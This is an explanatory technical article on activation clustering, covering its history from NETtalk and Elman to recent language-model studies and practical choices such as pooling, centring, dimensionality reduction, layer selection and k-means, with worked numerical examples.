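# Activation clustering as a way to find the sentence patterns a language model has learned

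## What activation clustering is and where it came from

Activation clustering is a way to find the sentence patterns a neural network has learned. A researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the numbers it computes internally for each one, groups sentences with similar numbers, and reads each group to work out what its sentences have in common.

Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, trained a network to label requests posted on Wikipedia as polite or impolite, using only the raw text and the politeness labels. They then read the requests that activated each of the network's internal units most. One unit's list included "thanks for the good advice" and "thanks for letting me know". That unit had become, more or less, a detector for the words "thanks for", even though the training data had no label for thanking.

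### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A neural network is a large arithmetic function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic element, the neuron or unit, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the labels. It doesn't specify what any hidden neuron should respond to, so finding out requires examining the trained network.

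A neural network needs words in the form of numbers. It usually gets them from word embeddings, each of which is a list of numbers that represents one word. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) describes a lookup table with an entry for each word in the dictionary, and training adjusts the entries along with the rest of the network. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) instead started with embeddings of 300 numbers per word that other researchers had derived from 100 billion words of Google News. In some versions, training adjusted these embeddings further.

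Sentences vary in length, while the layer that picks the label needs a list of fixed length. A convolutional text classifier, the kind of network Kim described and Aubakirova and Bansal used, gets from one to the other with filters and a maximum. A filter is a set of weights that covers a window of, say, three consecutive words. It slides along the sentence and produces one number at each position:

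$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

Here $x_{i:i+h-1}$ is the embeddings of the $h$ words in the window joined into one list, $w$ is the filter's weights, $b$ is a constant that training also adjusts, and $f$ is the simple function applied at the end. A sentence of $n$ words has $n-h+1$ windows, so a longer sentence yields more numbers. The next step, max-pooling, keeps only the largest number.

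Suppose a three-word filter passes over "thanks for letting me know" and gives the window "thanks for letting" a value of 2.1, "for letting me" 0.4 and "letting me know" 0 (invented figures). Pooling keeps the largest value, 2.1. Ten more words after "know" would add ten more windows, but the result would still be one number, no lower than 2.1. The politeness network had 75 filters for each of three window widths (three, four and five words), so it turned every request, whatever its length, into 225 numbers. A last layer turned those into probabilities for the two labels. In a network like this, a "neuron" is one filter after pooling, and the 225 numbers together are the sentence's activation vector.

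Max-pooling discards the winning window's position in the sentence. It also produces a value for every filter, however poor the match, so the "thanks for" filter gets a score even when a request contains nothing resembling thanks. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, tested how much these weak matches matter. They calculated a threshold for each filter in a movie-review classifier and set every pooled value below it to zero. This removed roughly 44% of the values, and the classifier did slightly better. A good part of an activation vector may therefore contribute only noise to the classification.

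In the same work, Jacovi and colleagues found that a single filter often responds to several distinct families of phrases, some of which never reach its highest scores. A researcher who reads only a neuron's highest-scoring examples can miss them. The "thanks for" unit may well respond only to that pattern, but a list of its best examples is not enough to establish this.

Today's large language models use a different design, the transformer. It keeps a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) and updates these vectors layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. It has no built-in step that reduces a sentence to a single short vector, so anyone clustering its activations has to choose which vectors to use. A 2026 forum post, *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, used one vector per token from a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave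 nearly 25 million vectors from 50,000 documents.

### Why similar activity should mean something

Activation clustering is based on the assumption that sentences a network treats alike produce similar activity inside it. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes this similarity as a by-product of training. A convolutional network that learns to predict labels also learns to turn sentences into vectors, and sentences with the same kind of predictive information end up close together.

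We can expect this in the politeness network because its last layer receives only the 225 pooled numbers. Two requests with identical vectors must therefore produce identical outputs, and two with nearly identical vectors will usually produce similar ones. But requests can also be classified the same way while activating different neurons, as can happen with "Thanks for letting me know" and "nice work so far on your rewrite", which can both be classified as polite. The method depends on these differences, because they let the clusters show the different ways the network reaches the same classification. If every polite request produced the same activity, clustering would only reproduce the two labels.

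"Alike" here means alike for the task, which may not be how a human reader would sort the sentences. For example, in the ready-made word embeddings that Kim used, the word closest to "bad" was "good", presumably because the two appear in the same grammatical positions. After training on movie-review sentiment, the four words closest to "bad" were "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid". Language models are trained to predict the next word, and according to the 2026 post, inputs that predict similar next words end up near each other. Clusters from such a model should therefore reflect what can follow a piece of text, and only indirectly what the text is about.

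Comparing clustering with saliency, another technique the politeness study used, shows what clustering offers. Saliency scores how much each part of an input affects the output. It comes from image recognition, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the input image. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, so the prediction is most sensitive to pixels with large gradients (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). For text, the calculation uses word embeddings instead of pixels. If $S_y(E)$ is the network's score for label $y$ given the embeddings $E$, a word's saliency comes from the size of $\partial S_y(E)/\partial e$ for the numbers $e$ in its embedding. Aubakirova and Bansal drew the results as heatmaps. In one request, the opening "hey" got little weight and "thanks for" got most of it.

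A saliency heatmap ranks the words within one sentence, so it cannot show that the sentence shares a pattern with others. Activation clustering compares whole sentences across a dataset and can reveal sentence-level patterns, such as asking a direct question, even when the sentences share few words. *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models* (Karlekar, Niu and Bansal, 2018) likewise uses clustering to find patterns across sentences and saliency to measure the importance of each word.

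The contrast is slightly oversimplified for convolutional networks. Each pooled number comes from one window of at most five words, so a single neuron can detect a sentence-level pattern only if a short phrase indicates it, as "Thanks for" indicates gratitude. A pattern spread over a whole sentence would have to show up in several neurons at once. Saliency also has an advantage over clustering because it starts from the output. A cluster shows that some sentences produce similar activity, but not how much that activity contributes to the output.

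### Where the method came from

Researchers were clustering hidden activity long before the politeness study. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg did it with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using a hidden layer of 80 units. They averaged the activity of those units over every occurrence of each letter-to-sound pairing (the letter "c" as in "cat", for instance), which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. They applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the nearest vectors first, then joins the resulting groups until all the vectors are in one tree. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Within those two groups, the vowels clustered mainly by letter and the consonants more by how they sound.

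They repeated the analysis on three NETtalk networks that had started training from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. They also tried to match individual units between networks, but could not find units with the same function. This is an early argument, and still a good one, for comparing whole patterns of activity instead of interpreting neurons one by one.

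Jeffrey Elman applied the idea to sentences in 1990. His network was recurrent, meaning that at each word it received both that word and a copy of its own hidden activity from the previous word. He trained it to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 artificial sentences, each two or three words long, built from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman coded each word as a string of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". The network could therefore learn about kinds of words only from their order.

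After training, Elman froze the weights, ran all 27,354 words through the network again and saved the activations of the 150 hidden units for each one. He averaged the vectors for each distinct word and clustered the 29 averages hierarchically. The resulting tree grouped the words into categories that nobody had given the network. Nouns were on one side and verbs on the other. The verbs divided further by whether they needed a direct object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals and food separate from breakable things.

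A colleague, Tony Plate, pointed out a problem with the averaging. Hidden activity in a recurrent network depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so the averages for those words might resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all the individual vectors as well. The tree kept its shape, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This answered Plate's objection but didn't quite settle what the network contributed, since the categories were already present in the word order of the sentences. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later paper on networks of this type, reported similar results from a wide range of methods for clustering the hidden units, but also found that the clusters appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the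 training sequences.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland used the technique around the same time in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988). They trained Elman's type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden activity held information about the whole path through the grammar so far when that information helped with prediction.

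The language papers that use the name "activation clustering" credit a different source, and the citation is somewhat misleading. They cite Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, which is better known for its object detector, R-CNN, and usually cited by the date of its 2014 conference version. To show what their image network had learned, Girshick and colleagues picked one unit and used it as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions held out from training, sorted the regions from highest to lowest activation, removed overlapping near-duplicates, and displayed the top 16. One unit responded to human faces, another to red blobs, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They chose not to average the regions so that they could see when a unit responded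 to more than one kind of image, as the last one did.

This method ranks inputs for one unit at a time. Girshick and colleagues did not cluster activations, though they did cluster some images by the objects they contained in order to split a dataset evenly. The politeness study stayed fairly close to their method. Its "clusters" are the sets of requests that activate a given neuron most strongly, and it examines the top of each set. The citation fits that use reasonably well, though calling these sets "clusters" is new.

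It fits two papers from 2018 less well. Karlekar and colleagues, working on the speech of dementia patients, and Karlekar and Bansal (2018), in *SafeCity*, working on reports of sexual harassment, both cite the image paper for activation clustering but describe a different method. They treat the activations of all $n$ neurons as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space and group nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This is much closer to NETtalk and to Elman, whose experiment is the starting point for the 2026 forum post. The name now covers two procedures, one that sorts sentences by their strongest neuron and one that sorts them by the distance between whole vectors, and a paper's citation of the image work does not show which one it used.

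## Turning each sentence into a set of activations

Grouping by strongest neuron and grouping by distance both start from a table with a row for each sentence, a column for each neuron and an activation in every cell. To build it, a researcher must decide which sentences to run, which layer to read, how to get one vector from a sentence of many tokens, and whether to rescale or shorten the vectors. These decisions can change the clusters a great deal.

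### An early example with text from five sources

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether language models separate kinds of text without labels. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, documents from the European Medicines Agency, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They ran these through several models, including BERT-base, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. For each sentence, they averaged the last layer's vectors over its tokens and compressed the average to 50 numbers. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture with five clusters, each described as a bell-shaped cloud of points.

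They scored the result by purity. Each cluster takes the label of the source that supplies most of its sentences, and purity is the share of all sentences whose own source matches their cluster's label:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |C_k \cap D_j|$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $C_k$ is the set of sentences in cluster $k$, and $D_j$ is the set from source $j$. In one run with BERT-base, the majority counts were 1,927, 1,767, 1,918, 1,413 and 1,726, which add up to 8,751 of 10,000 sentences, or 87.5%. The average over five runs was 87.7%. Word2vec, which gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 53.7%. LDA, an older topic model based on which words occur together, reached 24.3%.

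With five sources of equal size, no clustering can have a purity below 20%, so LDA did barely better than the minimum. LDA was a weak baseline, though, because it was trained only on these sentences, while the other models were trained on far more text. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters (one cluster per sentence would score 100%). With 15 clusters, word2vec reached 73.4% and BERT-base 88.4%, so the words alone are often enough to identify a sentence's source.

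The misplaced sentences were short, averaging 11.6 tokens compared with 20.5 for the whole collection. The subtitles cluster included 372 sentences from other sources, such as "What is Avonex?" from a medical document. Of these, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. These placements count as errors in the purity score, but they are useful to a researcher looking for sentence-level patterns because they show that the cluster had gathered questions and conversational language.

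### Which sentences to run

Training sentences show what the network learned from, but it may have memorised some of them. Held-out sentences show which patterns carry over to new text. Girshick and colleagues used held-out images, and Elman used the text he trained his network on.

In one comparison, the choice between training sentences and unseen ones made little difference. Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021), in *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, trained a translation model on about two million sentence pairs from four sources. They clustered the training sentences by k-means and assigned unseen sentences to the same clusters. For the English-to-Estonian model, purity was 67.2% on the training sentences and 72.6% and 70.7% on two unseen sets. A classifier trained on only a few thousand sentences can memorise them more easily, so this result may not hold for the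 small networks in the politeness and dementia studies.

A large language model's full training data is usually too big to run through the model or not public. As substitutes, Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists a representative collection of text or text from the one field of interest. The clusters will depend on which text is used, because they describe the chosen sentences as well as the model. A pattern that never occurs in the text cannot form a cluster. In BERT, the same neuron can also appear to detect different things in different datasets, which is a good reason to use more than one dataset.

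Mixing sources can also hide a subtle pattern such as politeness. If the sources differ strongly, the clusters may just separate them, as they did for Aharoni and Goldberg. Clustering each source separately and comparing the results avoids this. Sentence length causes similar trouble. Both models that Del and colleagues examined produced a cluster of extremely short sentences, averaging about four tokens, so it helps to check the lengths in a cluster before looking for a subtler pattern in it.

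### From many tokens to one vector

Researchers usually reduce a transformer's token vectors to a single sentence vector in one of three ways.

Researchers can average the activations over all tokens. This weights every token equally, so a pattern that appears in only one or two tokens' activations has little effect on the average for a long sentence.

Researchers using BERT can read the activations of a special token called CLS, which BERT places at the start of every input. BERT's tokens draw on the text both before and after them, and its training uses the CLS position for judgements about the whole input. GPT-style models, known as decoders, have no equivalent because each token draws only on earlier ones, so the first token has no information about the rest of the sentence.

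For a decoder, the alternative to averaging is to use the vector of the last token, the only token that can draw on the whole sentence. But training shapes this vector to predict the next token, which may have little to do with summarising the sentence. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to put the sentence inside a prompt that asks for its meaning "in one word", so that the next word is itself a summary.

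*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 such rules on three decoder models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 17 properties of text, including deference, for which the examples were polite and impolite messages. For each rule, Agarwal trained a simple classifier on the pooled vectors and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a text with the property higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing). The best rule, a window-based scheme called hierarchical pooling, reached 0.780. Averaging reached 0.770, the last token 0.764, and the first token, as expected, only 0.502.

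These averages include several properties that almost any rule detects. On properties of medium difficulty, such as deference, hierarchical pooling beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Hedging, a common politeness strategy, averaged only 0.405. Agarwal concludes that the chosen layers do not represent it well, but a score that far below guessing is odd, and the design may explain it. The texts without hedges were near-copies of those with them, so a classifier that has seen one copy during training may wrongly give the other the same label.

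Other comparisons disagree about whether to use the last token or average over tokens. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which locates the faulty step in an AI agent's work, got 39.2% accuracy on one benchmark with averaging and 29.1% with the last token. *M3DR* (2025), which builds a document-search model, scored 49.3 with the last token and 35.9 with averaging on a measure of ranking quality. The results probably differ because a model built for search can learn to put a summary in its last token, which ordinary language model training doesn't specifically encourage.

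All of this evidence is indirect for clustering, because a classifier trained on labels can pick out a faint direction in the vectors, while a clustering algorithm groups sentences by whatever varies most. For an ordinary decoder, averaging the token vectors looks like the safer starting point, with a second run using only the last token's vector.

### Removing what all sentences share

The vectors in a language model usually share a large common offset, so they lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. This affects comparisons by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite ones.

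Suppose a model has only two neurons. Two sentences of thanks have the activations (11, 2) and (9, 2), and two blunt commands have (11, -2) and (9, -2). The second neuron separates the two kinds, but the first is near 10 for every sentence. Centring subtracts the average vector, here (10, 0), and leaves (1, 2), (-1, 2), (1, -2) and (-1, -2).

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
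|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks (11, 2) and thanks (9, 2) | 2.0 | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| Thanks (11, 2) and command (11, -2) | 4.0 | 0.936 | -0.6 |
| Thanks (11, 2) and command (9, -2) | 4.5 | 0.922 | -1.0 |

Before centring, the vectors in every pair point in nearly the same direction, but afterwards thanks and commands point in clearly different directions. Centring does not change the straight-line distances, because it subtracts the same vector from every point. Ordinary k-means on unscaled vectors therefore does not need centring, but any method that uses angles does.

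The offset in real models is about this large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average vector in Gemma-2 grows in length from 25 to 424 across the layers. In the deeper layers, a typical word's average lies only 0.6 to 0.7 times that length from the centre. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compare the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. They clustered activations from one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and found that centring reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

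Many researchers also scale each vector to length 1. Rumbelow does both in one step before clustering:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu \rVert}$$

where $a$ is an activation vector and $\mu$ is the centre, estimated from a sample. The case for scaling rests on a common working assumption that a model represents features as directions, so that the angle between two vectors matters and their length does not. The cost is that scaling discards strength. In the politeness network the size of an activation records how well a phrase matched a filter, and scaling would make a faint match look like a strong one if the rest of the vector shrank in proportion.

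Even after centring, a few neurons can have values so large that they dominate the comparison. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports a layer in which one of 768 dimensions supplied 88% of the expected cosine similarity. Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation would give every neuron the same spread, but Brzozowski and Chung object that the individual coordinates of a transformer's main vectors are arbitrary, so there is no reason to give them equal weight. A milder option is clipping, which replaces the most extreme values with a fixed limit.

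Centring can also make fine comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's vectors for demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested. A researcher who wants to split one broad cluster into finer ones should probably try clustering both with and without centring.

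### Fewer dimensions

BERT-base has 768 numbers per vector, and larger models have thousands. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each of $d$ coordinates varies independently in a standard bell curve. The squared distance between two random points is then a sum of $d$ separate terms, with an average of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. Its relative spread is

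$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

If coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 100% of its mean in two dimensions, so some points are much closer together than others. In 768 dimensions it is about 5% of the mean, so all points are almost equally far apart. Distances between real activations vary more than this because their coordinates are correlated and they vary mainly along a smaller number of directions.

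Principal component analysis (PCA) uses that fact. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher then keeps only the first few dozen coordinates. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for directions along which the values are statistically independent of each other, which suits data where several separate causes affect the same neurons. One method for detecting poisoned sentences applies ICA before clustering.

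When Aharoni and Goldberg used PCA to compress the activations to 50 dimensions, five-cluster purity rose from 37.8% to 70.3% for GPT-2, an early decoder, but only from 85.7% to 87.7% for BERT-base.

Compressing the vectors more can make the clusters worse. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) used PCA to cut vectors to 64 dimensions because clustering at their scale would otherwise have taken too much computation. When they kept more dimensions, the texts within each cluster were more similar in how hard they were for a language model to predict.

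PCA also favours common patterns. A pattern that shifts the vectors of half the sentences contributes about 25 times as much variance as one that shifts 1% of them by the same amount. PCA can therefore remove a rare pattern before clustering starts.

### Which layer to read

Researchers usually take a classifier's activations from its last hidden layer, because the output depends only on that layer. Any pattern found there is available to the decision, though it may not affect it. In the politeness network, the pooled values are the only candidate.

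A language model's last layer is closest to the choice of the next token, which is a different task from grouping sentences. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that use text vectors, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of that gain comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores, which a researcher can't do without labels.

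A middle layer doesn't always work best. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) reports slightly higher topic purity on newsgroup posts with the last layer of a small model (52.0%) than with a layer three-quarters of the way up (51.2%) or a middle one (50.1%).

These scores rank layers but don't show what kind of information each one holds. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) examines this in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The study used about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words. Each had a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Each original sentence also had a paraphrase and translations into six languages.

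They measured whether sentences that were close neighbours in the model had twins that were also close neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours always match). Syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer when they joined the last six token vectors end to end. Averaging the token vectors instead lowered the score, since an average discards word order, but the score stayed above 0.4. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised the score for paraphrases, presumably because they put the same content in a different order.

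Acevedo and colleagues then tried to isolate the two kinds of information. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntactic centroid $S$, and averaged a sentence's translations to get a semantic centroid $T$. From each sentence vector $X$ they removed the part that lies along the centroid:

$$X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

and likewise for $T$. They did not subtract the whole centroid, because that can create similarity that was not there. If two vectors contain almost nothing along $S$, subtracting $S$ from both gives them a new direction in common.

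Removing the matching centroid greatly reduced the similarity between twins and between paraphrases, while removing a mismatched one generally reduced it less. For paraphrases, the effect was concentrated in the central layers. Two further tests, scored at the best layer for each condition, showed the separation more clearly. In the first, a linear classifier identified a sentence's part-of-speech sequence 85% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 10% without the syntactic part and stayed at 85% without the semantic part. In the second test, the correct paraphrase was among a sentence's three nearest candidates 85% of the time. This fell to 66% without the semantic part and rose to 90% without the syntactic part.

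The separation is incomplete. Removing syntax also lowered the neighbour score for paraphrases, and the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length. The sentences were also short and mostly machine-written.

The experiment compared matched sentences and did not search for clusters, so the following advice on choosing a layer is an inference from its results. Early layers should be better for grouping sentences by form, such as requests that begin with "Could you", because meaning has little influence there yet. Central layers should be better for grouping sentences like "thanks a lot" and "I'm very grateful", which share a meaning but hardly any words. But syntax is still strong in those layers, so a cluster there may reflect grammar. The right depth also varies by model. Qwen2-7b gave broadly similar results to DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma3-12b the similarity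 of paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. The layer halfway up would have been a poor choice for that model, so it is better to start by clustering at several depths.

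## Grouping sentences by strongest neuron or by distance

After building the table of activations, the researcher groups its rows. Strongest-neuron grouping uses only the largest activation in each row, while distance-based grouping compares whole rows, so the two methods can group the same sentences very differently.

### The same six sentences grouped in two ways

Suppose a network has only three neurons. Neuron A responds to thanks, B to direct questions and C to any mention of an edit. The table gives invented activations for six sentences.

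| Sentence | Content | A | B | C | Strongest neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Thanks for an edit | 5 | 0 | 4 | A |
| s2 | Thanks for an edit | 4 | 0 | 5 | C |
| s3 | Question about an edit | 0 | 5 | 4 | B |
| s4 | Question about an edit | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |
| s5 | Faint thanks | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| s6 | Faint question | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

Grouping by strongest neuron puts s1 and s5 under A, s3 and s6 under B, and s2 and s4 under C. A reader could easily name these groups thanks, questions and edits, even though s1 and s2 both thank someone for an edit and have nearly identical activations. They are in different groups only because A is slightly stronger than C in s1 and slightly weaker in s2.

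Distance-based grouping treats each sentence here as a point in three-dimensional space. The distance between s1 and s2 is $\sqrt{(5-4)^2 + (0-0)^2 + (4-5)^2} = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, while s1 and s5 are 5.7 apart. When the researcher asks for three groups, k-means gives {s1, s2}, {s3, s4} and {s5, s6}.

Thanks for an edit and questions about an edit now have separate groups. The group {s5, s6} is harder to name, because one sentence is a thank-you and the other is a question. They share no active neuron and are grouped only because all their activations are close to zero. Karlekar and colleagues describe k-means as grouping inputs that "maximally activate similar neurons", which fits {s1, s2} but not {s5, s6}.

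### How k-means finds its groups

K-means looks for the $k$ centroids that make this sum as small as possible:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j=1,\ldots,k} \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of sentence $i$, $n$ is the number of sentences and $c_j$ is the centroid of cluster $j$. The squared error $E$ is the sum of the squared distances from each $x_i$ to its nearest centroid.

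Trying every possible grouping would take far too long on a real dataset, so most people use a shortcut that Lloyd developed in 1957. (The name "k-means" comes from a related algorithm that MacQueen proposed in 1967.) It starts from $k$ centroids, often $k$ sentences picked at random. As *Breathing K-Means* (2020) sets out, it then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each sentence to its nearest centroid.
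2. Move each centroid to the average of the sentences assigned to it.

The algorithm stops when nothing changes. Neither step can raise $E$, because a sentence only switches to a closer centroid, and the average of a set of points is the location with the smallest total squared distance to them. There are finitely many ways to divide up the sentences, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

Suppose the starting centroids are s1, s3 and s5. Sentence s2 is nearest to s1, s4 to s3 and s6 to s5, so $E$ is 6. The centroids then move to (4.5, 0, 4.5), (0, 4.5, 4.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and $E$ falls to 3. Assigning the sentences again changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

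Strongest-neuron grouping gives an $E$ of 48, because the two sentences in each pair are $\sqrt{32}$ apart and each pair contributes 16. This shows how different two sentences with the same strongest neuron can be. It doesn't make strongest-neuron grouping a worse method than k-means, because only k-means is designed to minimise $E$.

### What each grouping reveals and hides

Grouping sentences by strongest neuron links each group to one neuron. If a group contains sentences that express thanks, the researcher knows which neuron to examine and can switch it off to see what changes. The researcher also doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and because the method has no random start, a second run gives the same result.

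The main weakness of grouping by strongest neuron is that it compares activations across neurons, which makes sense only if the neurons have similar scales. If C's activations were all 50% larger, C would be the strongest neuron for s1, s2, s3 and s4, leaving only s5 for A and s6 for B. Yet C might be no more important to the network, because the next layer could give it a smaller weight. In a transformer, where a few neurons can have enormous values, nearly every sentence could end up in the same group.

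Ranking the sentences separately for each neuron, as Girshick and colleagues did with image regions, avoids this problem. In the example, the top two sentences are s1 and s2 for A, s3 and s4 for B, and s2 and s4 for C. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its list, and a sentence can appear on more than one list, as s2 does. Aubakirova and Bansal combine this ranking with grouping by strongest neuron.

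Even ranking can miss a pattern that is spread over several neurons. Suppose a network represents thanks by moderate activity in ten neurons, each of which responds more strongly to something else. Sentences that express thanks would then not be at the top of any neuron's list. Grouping by distance could still find them, because it compares sentences across all ten neurons at once.

Strongest-neuron grouping can also produce many groups, since every neuron that is strongest for at least one sentence gets its own. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried a modern version in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and grouped tokens by their strongest direction. On a collection of movie reviews, this produced 601 groups, but only about 22% of them appeared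 in the test data.

Distance-based grouping handles weak activity poorly, as {s5, s6} shows. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the difference in strength. Sentence s1 becomes (0.78, 0, 0.62), while s5 stays at (1, 0, 0). K-means with two groups now gives {s1, s2, s5} for thanks and {s3, s4, s6} for questions. This is an improvement if s5 is a brief thank-you, but a mistake if its activation of 1 is just noise. The groups also no longer separate the edits from other sentences, because both groups contain edits.

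Another problem is that duplicate neurons give a pattern extra weight. If ten neurons respond to expressions of thanks and one responds to question marks, expressions of thanks have ten times as much influence on the squared distance as question marks. The clusters may then reflect how many neurons detect a pattern more than how much the pattern matters to the output.

Connecting a distance-based cluster to particular neurons also takes an extra step. The simplest way is to look at the largest values in the cluster's centroid. For {s1, s2}, the centroid is (4.5, 0, 4.5), which shows that the cluster combines A and C.

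### Random starts and stability

*Local Search k-means++ with Foresight* (2024) distinguishes two reasons for a bad k-means result. Either the algorithm missed the grouping with the lowest error, or it found that grouping but the researcher needs a different one. More runs can help only in the first case.

K-means can stop without finding the best grouping. Suppose a run on the six sentences reaches the groups {s1}, {s2} and {s3, s4, s5, s6}. Every sentence is already nearest to its own centroid, so the algorithm stops with an error of 38.5, even though another grouping has an error of 3. Such a stopping point is called a local minimum.

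Running the algorithm from many random starts and keeping the result with the lowest error doesn't always give a good solution. *The k-means-u\* algorithm* (2017) describes a test problem with 36 centroids in which one solution had an error 33% above the known optimum. Even the best of 1,000 runs was usually far from that optimum.

A better remedy is to choose the starting centroids with k-means++, which picks the first sentence at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If s1 comes first, the squared distances of s2 to s6 are 2, 50, 42, 32 and 42. The near-duplicate s2 has a 2 in 168 chance of being picked next, about 1%, compared with 20% if all five were equally likely.

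The method comes with a guarantee, which *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (2025) gives as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[E]}{E_{\text{best}}} \le 8(\ln k + 2)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[E]$ is the average error over random starts and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest possible error. For three clusters this allows an average error about 25 times the best one, so the guarantee is loose. It is still worth running k-means++ several times.

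Keeping only the best run discards useful information about how much the runs differ. For example, if the researcher splits the unscaled sentences into two groups, two different groupings reach the lowest possible error of 39.5. One separates {s1, s2} from the rest, and the other separates {s3, s4}. The start determines which one the researcher sees.

We can measure how well two runs agree by counting the pairs of sentences that both runs put together or both keep apart. The two groupings here agree on only 7 of the 15 pairs. The only pairs that both put together are s1 with s2, s3 with s4, and s5 with s6, which are the three groups that k-means finds with k = 3. Comparing runs can show which sentences reliably belong together, even when no single run gives the right groups.

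Different runs of k-means can produce different groupings with the same overall score, just as both groupings above have an error of 39.5. Yu and colleagues ran k-means from three random starts on each combination of model and dataset, and measured how much the clusters' directions affected the model's confidence. For the nine combinations in their main results, the scores varied by 0.003 or less. This suggests that the average cluster's effect is stable across starts, but it doesn't show that the runs found the same clusters.

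### Choosing the number of groups

We can't choose $k$ by minimizing the error alone, because the lowest possible error keeps falling as $k$ grows and reaches zero when every sentence has its own cluster. The elbow method is to plot the error against $k$ and find the point after which extra clusters reduce it only slightly.

The silhouette score also takes the separation between clusters into account. For sentence $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other sentences in its cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the sentences in another cluster, using whichever cluster makes this smallest. Then

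$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

A value near 1 means the sentence is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value of 0 means it is on a boundary between clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. A sentence alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all sentences.

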